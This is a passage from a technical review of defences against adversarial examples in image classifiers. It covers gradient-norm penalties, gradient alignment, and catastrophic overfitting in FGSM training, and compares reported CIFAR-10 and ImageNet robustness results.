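Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L1 norm of the gradient matches an L-infinity budget. With that norm and λ equal to ε, the objective is exactly the first-order estimate of the loss after an attack.

To train on this objective, the computer needs its derivative with respect to the network's weights, and g is itself a derivative. Double backpropagation handles this as follows:

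1. Run the image forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Run backwards to the pixels to get g, keeping a record of every operation.
3. Compute the norm of g and add it, times λ, to the loss.
4. Run backwards again, through both the forward pass and the first backward pass, to get the derivative of the total with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights.

For the L1 norm, the penalty's derivative with respect to a weight w is the sum over all colour values of sign(g_i) · ∂²L/∂x_i∂w. Step 4 computes this sum directly, without storing the full table of mixed second derivatives.

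Training for small gradients predates the discovery of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, used it to help networks read characters that they had not seen in training. They explained in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) that for a network to generalise well, small changes to its input should not change its output.

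### First tests as a defence

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived training for small gradients as a defence by penalising the gradient's squared L2 norm. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and photographs of house numbers. The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples built on other networks, and at budgets above 0.3 they were generally more resistant than networks trained on FGSM examples. However, they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.

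Attacks on the penalised networks also had to change the pictures more visibly. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at MNIST digits that one attack had altered until the network classified them as a chosen wrong digit. They agreed with the wrong digit for 16.4 percent of the images made against a penalised network and 2.0 percent of those made against an undefended one.

These budgets are much larger than 8/255, since 0.3 is about 77/255. They are also too large for the first-order equivalence between FGSM training and a gradient penalty to hold. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that training on a mix of clean images and FGSM images made at 0.3 left the gradients about as large as ordinary training did.

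Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 at standard budgets. They also replaced double backpropagation with something cheaper. They compute the gradient once, take a short step of length h along it (or along its signs, for the L1 norm), and penalise

((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)²

where d is the direction of the step, which they hold fixed while updating the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks this was roughly 50 percent faster than double backpropagation.

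They motivate the penalty with a guarantee. Let m be an image's margin, g the gradient of the CW loss, and ω the largest amount by which that loss can exceed its tangent within the budget. The image is safe from every attack of size ε if

(m − ω)/‖g‖₁ ≥ ε

With a margin of 2, a gradient norm of 30 and an ω of 0.5, the left side is 0.05, or about 13/255, so the image is safe at 8/255. If ω is 2 or more, the formula guarantees nothing, however small the gradient. A penalty on g alone therefore works only if it also happens to leave the margin large and the loss fairly linear.

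Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks with a penalty on the squared L1 norm and attacked 1,000 images with four methods, keeping the most successful for each image. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their results are:

| Training | Clean (percent) | 2/255 (percent) | 8/255 (percent) | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
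| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, trained at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, trained at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

The stronger penalty raised accuracy at 8/255 from 1 to 41 percent, so it clearly works. At that attack size, the network adversarially trained for 8/255 was still almost 13 points ahead of the penalised one, though it lost 7 points of clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman put the gap with adversarial training at about 5 points, which at 8/255 is true only of the network trained for attacks of 2/255. At 2/255, the penalised network was within 2 points of the better adversarially trained one.

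Their guarantee was less reliable than their defence because they could only estimate ω from samples. For the strongly penalised network, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3 percent at 8/255, but the attacks reached 58.7 percent.

The penalty did much less on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained with the stronger penalty had the correct label among its top five predictions for 47 percent of images at an attack budget of 2/255, but for only 4 percent at 8/255. The ImageNet penalty used the squared L2 norm, the wrong norm for an L-infinity attack.

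### Near-parity on ImageNet at 4/255

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got far better results with a modern architecture. They used a Swin-B, an image transformer, which processes patches of the image with attention instead of relying on convolutions. They started from a network with ordinary training and trained it for 100 more epochs on

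0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ, which is 0.225, accounts for the rescaling of the pixels before they enter the network. The objective is the first-order estimate of the attacked loss with the gradient term weighted one and a half times as heavily as the formula requires. The adversarially trained network in the comparison started from the same kind of checkpoint and trained against PGD with three steps at 4/255.

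| AutoAttack accuracy (percent) | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalised network was trained without attacked images and reached 92 percent of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. Each batch took 63 percent as long to process as in adversarial training. A heavier penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48 percent but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

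The gap to adversarial training is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. It roughly triples with the first doubling of the budget and almost quadruples with the second. An error that grows with the square of the budget would quadruple each time. The match is only suggestive, because the gap is measured in accuracy, not loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also note that adversarial training at a smaller ε might have done better at the smaller budgets.

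Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10 points at every budget up to 32/255. The small gap means less at the largest budgets, where both networks approach zero accuracy and no large gap is possible.

The checks here are fairly convincing evidence that training a network to have small gradients does more than hide information from gradient attacks. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks broke only another 0.02 percent of images. Examples built on the adversarially trained network were also less effective, leaving the penalised network with 63.59 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent under PGD on its own gradients.

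The result is strong evidence that training for small gradients causes robustness. It is weaker evidence that the small gradient at the clean image is what does the protecting, because the loss around the images changed in other ways too:

| Average over ImageNet images | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | about 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
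| Departure from linearity at random points | 0.0036 | 0.000019 | 0.000008 |

The gradient shrank by a factor of about 90 and the curvature by a factor of about a million, although the objective has no curvature term. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute 92 percent of state-of-the-art robustness to the small gradient norm, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the smaller gradient from that of the lower curvature.

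The two robust networks also have the same average gradient at clean images but differ by 4.5 points under attack. To see why, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured both networks along straight lines from clean images towards PGD examples. The penalised network's loss was lower than the other's very close to the clean image but higher further out, and its gradient norm and curvature grew faster. Measurements at the clean image alone would have missed the difference that made one network more robust.

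Theory gives some reason to expect adversarial training and training for small gradients to agree at small budgets. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* studies an objective closely related to adversarial training, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the budget shrinks and the data and the width grow, the solutions approach a classifier that minimises the loss. Where several classifiers tie, the limit is one that minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity, so adversarial training itself favours small gradients in that limit.

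The theorem's limit is far from practical dataset sizes. One schedule that satisfies the theorem sets ε to n^(−1/3) for n training images. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this gives 0.027, or 7/255, which is close to the standard budget. But the proof also requires (log n)^1.5/(ε√n) to approach zero, and for CIFAR-10 it is still about 5.9. With a trillion images and the same schedule, it would be about 1.5.

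### ReLU against smooth activations

Before 2024, gradient penalties were thought to work poorly on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the earlier failures largely to ReLU. They took a normally trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLU units with GeLU or SiLU, which are smooth functions of similar shape, and briefly retrained it. They then trained each version for 50 epochs, either with a gradient penalty or adversarially.

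| Training | Activation | Clean (percent) | AutoAttack at 4/255 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Changing ReLU to GeLU is worth 23 points with the penalty and 1 point with adversarial training.

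Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference to optimisation. The penalty depends on the network's gradient, which in a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Gradient descent on the weights relies on the objective changing smoothly, so it is not guaranteed to make progress.

For example, suppose a hidden unit contributes a · σ(wx + b) to a logit, where σ is the activation function. Its slope with respect to the input is a · w · σ′(wx + b), and the derivative of this slope with respect to the bias b is a · w · σ″(wx + b). For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink. Raising b past the kink changes the slope from 0 to a · w, but the derivative is zero on both sides and so doesn't reflect the jump. For GeLU, the derivative is nonzero around the switching point, so training can account for the change. The bias of a ReLU unit still gets some signal through the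 predicted probabilities, which also enter the gradient of the loss, but that signal doesn't reflect the most abrupt changes in slope.

The penalised ReLU network's accuracy on clean images fell to 17 percent, so it never learned the task at that penalty strength. ReLU could also undermine the prediction in another way. Its slope changes abruptly at zero, so a gradient measured at the clean image may not predict how the network behaves past that change. But if that were the main problem here, the network should have classified clean images well, had small gradients, and then failed under attack.

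Adversarial training can produce ReLU networks with small gradients and real robustness, but training for small gradients has trouble reaching them. Other training details also suggest that the problem lies in the training, since even smooth networks collapsed when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a high initial learning rate or an optimiser that did not adapt its step sizes.

Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU networks, as Finlay and Oberman reached 41 percent at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with them. A smaller dataset and a milder penalty may be the simpler explanation. Their finite step might also help, since it compares the loss at two points and can detect a kink between them. But with h at 0.01 and colour values between 0 and 1, the step moves each value by only about 0.05 levels out of 255, so it would cross few kinks.

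### The evidence at 8/255 on CIFAR-10

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran one experiment at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, using a PreActResNet-18. After 300 epochs, the penalised network had 46.66 percent accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, and 39.60 percent under AutoAttack. Their adversarially trained network had 48.85 and 42.05 percent. Both networks were about 7 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, so PGD overestimated their robustness by about the same amount.

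The gap of 2.45 points under AutoAttack makes the penalty look better than it is, because the baseline is weak, with a clean accuracy of only 69.81 percent against 77.74 percent for the penalised network. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95 percent under AutoAttack for the same architecture after adversarial training with 10 PGD steps. The penalised network is 7 points below that. Still, ordinary training gave 0 percent, and a penalty applied only at clean images reached more than four fifths of the AutoAttack accuracy that adversarial training achieves.

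No independent replication of this experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. The most closely related recent papers test other penalties, and their tests are less severe. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) penalized derivatives layer by layer and reported a small gain under a weak attack, with accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 rising by 1.04 ± 0.6 points. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) tried a sensitivity penalty on MNIST, but its reported accuracies at a budget of 0.004 lie between 99.31 and 99.42 percent, too close together to support a ranking.

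The evidence for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 therefore comes mainly from two studies, both of which found that penalised networks had a robust accuracy of around 40 percent. Their results agree well, even though they used different networks, penalties and attacks.

### Aligning gradients with edges

Robust networks usually have small gradients, and those gradients are also distributed differently across the picture. In an ordinary Swin-B, the gradient is largest in the flat parts. Its correlation with edge strength, on logarithmic scales, is about −0.45, compared with about +0.56 in both the gradient-penalised and the adversarially trained network.

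Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this pattern causes robustness or only accompanies it. For each training image, they picked a class at random, favouring those with high predicted probability, and computed the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the pixels. They then trained the network to increase the cosine similarity between this gradient and a map of the image's edges. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the objective does not directly penalise large gradients.

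The resulting network had 76.80 percent clean accuracy and 35.02 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, up from zero. Its accuracy under attack was about 60 percent of what adversarial training achieved.

This does not rule out the gradient's size as the cause of vulnerability, because the objective can reduce first-order vulnerability without reducing the gradient's L2 norm. An L-infinity attacker exploits the gradient's L1 norm. Edges cover only part of a picture, so a gradient concentrated on them can have a smaller L1 norm for the same L2 norm. For example, a gradient spread evenly over a tenth of the colour values has an L1 norm only 32 percent as large as one with the same L2 norm spread evenly over all of them.

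Aligning several classes with the same map could matter even more. If the gradients of two competing logits point the same way, an attack pushes both logits up or down together. The label depends only on the difference between them, the margin, whose gradient can be small even when each logit's gradient is large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report this network's average gradient norm, so the edge objective may work largely by shrinking the margin's gradients.

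They conclude that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but their own failed variants make this doubtful. When they aligned the absolute value of the class gradient with the edges, training succeeded and the maps looked like the image, but the network was not robust, so looking like the image is evidently not enough. The gradient's sign was flipping rapidly between neighbouring pixels, which the absolute value hid. A third version, using the gradient of the loss, made no progress after 27 epochs.

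Adversarially trained networks also have unusually many near-zero gradient entries in the green channel, but this appears to be a by-product of their robustness. Doubling the penalty on green did not improve the penalised network's robust accuracy, which slipped from 51.66 to 51.38 percent.

### DeepDefense

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) also controls the gradient's direction. At each of the first three layers, its objective rewards the gradient of the loss for pointing the same way as the layer's input, which at the first layer is the image x. If the gradient is exactly parallel to x, a small change at right angles to x has no first-order effect on the loss.

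However, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 has no reason to keep the perturbation at right angles to x, because the first-order damage is ε‖g‖₁ whichever way g points. Pixels here are scaled from −1 to 1, so when g is parallel to x, the attacker only has to raise the contrast.

The alignment is also weaker outside the training set. In the version that aligned only the first layer, the average cosine at that layer was about 0.94 on training images and 0.47 on test images. The three-layer version reached 0.54 on test images. At that cosine, the part of the gradient perpendicular to x still has 84 percent of the gradient's length, so most of what the method was meant to remove remains.

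Lin and colleagues report large gains on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| Accuracy (percent) | Ordinary | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28 | 24.62 | 74.57 |
| APGD | 0.12 | 42.52 | 57.82 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00 | 28.04 | 19.35 |
| Square Attack | 8.13 | 27.90 | 57.25 |
| AutoAttack | 86.34 | 87.53 | 86.54 |

Either the AutoAttack test failed or its budget was not comparable to the one used for targeted APGD. The ordinary network reportedly kept 86 percent accuracy under AutoAttack but none under targeted APGD, which is one of the attacks AutoAttack includes. Budgets may differ between other rows too, since the adversarially trained network did far worse under PGD than under APGD, which is normally stronger. The table doesn't list the budgets, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

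Lin and colleagues warn that regularising gradients probably gives little protection against attacks that don't use gradients. Their evidence is a figure showing a single example, in which all their networks looked similarly vulnerable to the OnePixel attack. OnePixel may change one pixel by any amount, so it lies outside the 8/255 budget. But DeepDefense did twice as well as adversarial training under Square Attack, which also uses no gradients. Under targeted APGD, a gradient attack, DeepDefense was 9 points less accurate than the network with ordinary adversarial training.

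## Why can a network withstand one gradient step and fail against PGD?

FGSM training, which updates the weights on images altered by a single FGSM step, needs the least computation of any form of adversarial training. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it works for a while, but then the network loses all its resistance to PGD, often within a single pass through the training data, while becoming much better at resisting FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this failure in 2020 and called it catastrophic overfitting. The networks that Qin and colleagues trained with one or two attack steps, which had strongly nonlinear losses and no robust accuracy, are probably examples of it.

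### The collapse at 8/255

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 through the collapse, which came at around epoch 23 of 30. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 percent above the loss under FGSM, so a single gradient step was nearly as strong an attack as PGD.

| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After |
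|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM (percent) | 43.5 | 86.7 |
| Accuracy under PGD (percent) | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment measures how well the gradient at a clean image keeps its direction elsewhere in the budget. To compute it, one adds a separate random number η_i between −ε and ε to each colour value, takes the gradient at the resulting point, and finds the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the one at the clean image:

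alignment = average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

The average runs over images and random points. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way everywhere, and a value near 0 means gradients at different points are nearly perpendicular.

The cosine also indicates roughly how useful the clean gradient is to an attacker. If the entries of the two gradients are jointly normal with mean zero, the cosine equals the fraction of the steepest possible rise in loss at the other point that an attacker achieves by moving along the signs of the clean gradient. That fraction would be 95 percent before the collapse and 5 percent after it. Real gradients are more concentrated than a normal distribution allows, so these figures are only a guide.

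Alignment describes the direction of the attack, not the size of the damage. In logistic regression, alignment is exactly 1, but the first-order estimate of the damage is still too low.

FGSM training allows the collapse because it penalises the loss at only one point per image. Training can lower that loss by making the network correct throughout the budget, or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image leads to a point where the loss is low. PGD training mostly prevents the second outcome because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can change direction to avoid that point.

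Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, found the same failure in their FGSM-trained network. Its accuracy was 88.6 percent on clean images and 78.4 percent under FGSM, but 0.0 percent under PGD and AutoAttack. They also measured the difference between the actual loss at the FGSM point and the first-order prediction. This error jumped when the network collapsed, but stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, a multi-step method.

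### A network with four filters

The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255, using a network with one convolutional layer of four 3 by 3 filters, followed by ReLU units and one fully connected layer. PGD accuracy and gradient alignment fell together at around epoch 6.

The network is small enough to inspect filter by filter. One of its four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that subtracts a pixel's neighbours from the pixel and so amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights and the weights leading out of it grew much larger after the collapse, while those of the other filters did not. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

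The mechanism is easiest to see in a network that has only this filter. At each position in the image, the filter's ReLU is either on or off, and only the positions that are on contribute to the gradient. If all positions carry equal weight in the output, the alignment is

(positions on at both points) / √(positions on at x × positions on at x + η)

On a clean image, the Laplace filter's output is mostly negative, so few units are on. A little random noise switches on nearly half the units. If 10 of 1,000 positions are on at the clean image and 500 are on after the noise, the alignment is only 10/√5,000, or 0.14, even when the original 10 all stay on. The clean gradient contains almost no information about the hundreds of positions that an attack can switch on. An ordinary filter's output hardly changes under the same noise, so its units stay as they were.

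The alignment is high when training starts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it is at least 0.5 at any budget, and close to 1 at small budgets, for a single-layer network with random weights and very many filters and image patches. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. FGSM is therefore a good attack early on, and the nonlinearity that defeats it develops during training. They could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so the four-filter network shows one way it can happen, which may not be the usual one.

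### The budget at which FGSM training fails

On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training works up to a budget of 6/255. Adding the random start proposed by Wong and colleagues extends the range to 9/255, but accuracy is 0 percent at 10/255. The standard budget of 8/255 lies between the two limits, so at this budget FGSM training produces a fairly robust network with the random start and a defenceless one without it.

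Training with a random start takes a single PGD step of size 1.25ε from a random point in the budget. Wong and colleagues suggested that this helps because it makes the training examples more varied. FGSM changes every colour value by exactly ε, whereas a random start also produces smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by removing the variety from PGD training. They ran ten PGD steps and then moved every colour value to the nearest edge of the budget, so the network trained only on changes of exactly 8/255. The network reached 50.64 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48 percent for ordinary PGD training, so variety is not essential.

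Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. A colour value whose gradient entry is positive begins somewhere between −ε and ε and moves up by 1.25ε. In 62.5 percent of cases it overshoots, and the projection returns it to ε. Otherwise it ends between 0.25ε and ε. For a step size α of at most 2ε, the average squared change per colour value is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

For α = 1.25ε this is 0.79ε². The typical change is its square root, 0.89ε, or about 7/255 at a budget of 8/255. The second-order error of the linear approximation grows with the squared length of the perturbation, so it is about 21 percent smaller than for a change of ε in every coordinate, if the direction and the curvature stay the same.

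That argument assumes a smooth loss, so they also checked it on ReLU networks. They took FGSM perturbations of 8/255 and set varying fractions of the entries to zero, which shortens the perturbation without changing its largest entry. The error of the linear estimate depended strongly on the perturbation's length in both normally trained and PGD-trained networks.

If length is what matters, a shorter FGSM step should work as well as a random start. The two performed almost equally when training was stopped before any collapse, with 45.35 percent accuracy under PGD at 8/255 for FGSM steps of 7/255 and 45.60 percent for random starts. Full steps of 8/255 gave only 36.35 percent.

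Length can't be the whole explanation. *SORA* describes N-FGSM, a 2022 method that adds larger random noise, usually up to twice the budget, then takes a full FGSM step and drops the projection. The total change is about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's. If length alone caused collapse, N-FGSM would collapse sooner than plain FGSM, but it still works at 16/255. The noise must therefore also help in some other way, perhaps by forcing the network to behave consistently over a wider region.

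The length limit differs between datasets. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, has images the same size as CIFAR-10's, but training with random starts already fails on SVHN at 8/255.

### How GradAlign keeps the one-step prediction accurate

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose a more direct remedy, GradAlign, which adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to the FGSM training loss:

L(x + δ_FGSM) + λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)))

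If the penalty keeps the cosine near 1, PGD ends close to the FGSM point, so training on FGSM examples has nearly the same effect as training on PGD examples. Unlike Qin and colleagues' local linearity regulariser, the penalty needs no search, because it compares the clean gradient with the gradient at one random point. But it needs double backpropagation, so training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

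Measuring alignment at a random point may be a weakness, since an attacker chooses a direction in which the loss may curve more than average. In these experiments, though, alignment at random points closely tracked the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations.

The next table gives averages over five ResNet-18 networks per method, trained without early stopping. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, at the budget used in training.

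| Training method | Clean accuracy, 8/255 (percent) | Robust accuracy, 8/255 (percent) | Robust accuracy, 16/255 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32 | 45.10 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 28.88 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15 | 48.43 | 9.92 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88 | 50.04 | 33.24 |

GradAlign prevents the collapse at both budgets but remains 2.5 points behind ten-step PGD training at 8/255 and 4.4 points behind at 16/255. Its advantage over random starts at 8/255 is smaller under AutoAttack, where accuracy is 44.54 percent with GradAlign and 42.80 percent with a random start. The penalty also prevents the collapse at 32/255, but clean accuracy falls to 23 percent at that budget.

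Two-step PGD training can also fail. At 16/255, its robust accuracy averaged 9.92 percent with a standard deviation of 14 points, so it collapsed in some runs and not in others. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.80 percent. At 8/255, where two-step training didn't collapse, GradAlign didn't help.

Other gradient penalties can also keep FGSM training from failing. At 8/255, a penalty on the squared L2 norm of the gradient gave 46.69 percent accuracy and a curvature penalty similar to CURE gave 47.25 percent, both close to GradAlign's 47.58 percent. At 16/255, they gave 13.64 and 25.38 percent, and the norm penalty's results varied widely. A small gradient at the clean image therefore protects less reliably than a gradient that keeps its direction, at least when training uses FGSM examples.

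Li and Yu penalised the error of the linear estimate itself, measured at the point that a one-step attack reaches. Their network's accuracy was 49.6 percent under PGD and 44.3 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 46.8 and 44.1 percent for GradAlign in the same tests. The two methods performed almost equally under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, but Li and Yu's took less than half as long per epoch.

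### One-step training under AutoAttack

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) tested several one-step methods under AutoAttack. The networks were WideResNet-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10, with three runs per setting. The paper's own method, l^p-FGSM, uses neither noise nor an added penalty.

| Budget | FGSM (percent) | Random start (percent) | N-FGSM (percent) | l^p-FGSM (percent) |
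|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72 | 71.47 | 73.14 | 76.14 |
| 4/255 | 61.58 | 54.85 | 59.81 | 62.12 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 35.77 | 41.65 | 42.43 |
| 12/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.17 | 32.13 |
| 16/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.50 | 25.89 |

Plain FGSM training is within a point of the best method in the table at 4/255 but leaves no robustness at 8/255. The FGSM networks at the two budgets have similar clean accuracy, 87.86 and 84.89 percent, so a test on unaltered images would not reveal which one had failed.

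l^p-FGSM replaces the L-infinity step with one that fits an L_p budget, where p can be anything from 2 upwards. With 1/p + 1/q = 1, it changes colour value i by

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

As p grows without limit, q approaches 1 and the step becomes FGSM. At p = 2 the step is parallel to the gradient. Intermediate values of p give a step similar to FGSM's, but with smaller changes wherever the gradient entry is very small.

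Mehouachi and Jabari make this change because they explain the collapse differently, attributing it to gradients that concentrate on a few colour values. They measure concentration by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which is 1 if a single value has all the gradient and 3,072 if every value has an equal share. Dividing this measure by 3,072 gives the squared cosine between the gradient and its sign vector. A gradient spread evenly over a tenth of the colour values has a cosine of 0.32 with the FGSM step, because FGSM moves the other nine tenths by the full budget without any guidance from the gradient. The measure dropped sharply when their networks collapsed, so their method chooses p separately for each image, using a lower p for a more concentrated gradient.

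The results don't distinguish this account from the one based on step length, because lowering p also shortens the step. With p held fixed, CIFAR-10 training collapsed once p exceeded roughly 16 to 32. The root-mean-square change per colour value is at most 4.8/255 at p = 16 and 6.2/255 at p = 32. These values are close to the 6/255 limit for plain FGSM training in the earlier experiments, although the networks differed.

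l^p-FGSM's accuracy at 8/255 is 42.43 percent under AutoAttack but 51.31 percent under PGD with 50 steps. This gap of 9 points probably overstates the difference between the attacks. The clean accuracies reported with the two figures are 79.81 and 81.67 percent, so they may come from different training runs. The random-start figures certainly can't describe the same networks, since they show 0.00 percent under PGD and 35.77 percent under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

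In a cleaner comparison, Mehouachi and Jabari later ran PGD-50 and AutoAttack on the same ResNet-18 networks, trained with l^p-FGSM under the rules of the FastAT Benchmark, a 2026 comparison of fast training methods by Pan and Yao. Accuracy was 51.97 percent under PGD-50 and 46.77 percent under AutoAttack, a gap of 5 points. In the benchmark, the gap was 2 points for ordinary PGD training and 13 for SSAT, another one-step method. PGD can therefore overestimate a network's robustness even when the network doesn't totally collapse under it.

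The best one-step methods now come close to multi-step training. In the benchmark, NuAT reached 50.10 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49 percent using more than twice the compute. Adding noise and a consistency penalty to l^p-FGSM gave 49.62 percent. With the plain FGSM step instead, training collapsed in one of three runs, so the choice of step still matters.

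### ImageNet

FGSM training does not collapse on ImageNet at the standard budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 with plain FGSM and measured 42.1 percent accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 30.6 percent at 4/255. GradAlign gave almost the same results. Gradient alignment declined gradually during training, as it does with PGD training on CIFAR-10.

This is surprising if the absolute length of the perturbation determines when training fails. Changing every pixel value in a 224 by 224 photograph by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 6.1, compared with 1.74 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Either the gradients of networks trained on ImageNet stay aligned over longer distances, or other features of the data and training matter more than length.

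At 6/255 the evidence conflicts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training kept 20.6 percent accuracy, while the random-start version collapsed to 0.1 percent after about three epochs. Results that Mehouachi and Jabari take from the N-FGSM paper show the reverse, with 0.08 percent for plain FGSM and 16.49 percent with a random start. The second set of networks started from pretrained weights, which may explain the difference. Chance may also explain it, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat their ImageNet runs.

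### Can a network stay robust without local linearity?

The experiments with GradAlign and with Li and Yu's penalty are good evidence that keeping the loss nearly linear prevents the collapse, but they don't show that a network needs a nearly linear loss to avoid it.

Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, argue that a network can lose gradient alignment without losing its robustness to PGD. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255 and measured its robust accuracy under PGD-10. Robust accuracy kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably. It dropped at around epoch 20 but had recovered by epoch 60, when alignment was almost zero. With the GradAlign regularizer, alignment stayed high and robust accuracy never dropped.

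This result is a limited counterexample to the claim that low alignment always means collapse. The network was much smaller and much less accurate than a ResNet-18, and the test used only 1,000 images. PGD-10 is also a fairly weak attack on a network whose gradients change direction between neighbouring points, so part of the recovery might disappear under AutoAttack.

Penalising nonlinearity does not guarantee robustness either. ELLE, the linearity penalty described earlier, averaged 32.46 percent accuracy under AutoAttack over three benchmark runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. That spread implies at least one run ended with very little robustness. The penalty may have been too weak in that run, or the random points at which ELLE checks linearity may have missed the regions where the loss was nonlinear.

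### Explanations from 2026

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) looks for the cause in the weights. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44 to 11 percent while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. In more frequent measurements, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Misalignment therefore came before the collapse, as in Sivashankar and Selvam's small network, but by less than one epoch instead of many.

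The same study compares the current weights with a running average of past weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss varied by at most 7.5 percent, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77 percent of its starting value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not push them back.

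A change of 7.5 percent may be a sizeable part of the range available to the loss. The benchmark protocol that Pan followed uses label smoothing, which trains the network towards probabilities well below 1 for the correct class. At the protocol's setting, the loss can't fall below about 1.5, and random guessing gives 2.3. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, accuracy under FGSM doubled during the collapse, which suggests that training can also gain from the collapse.

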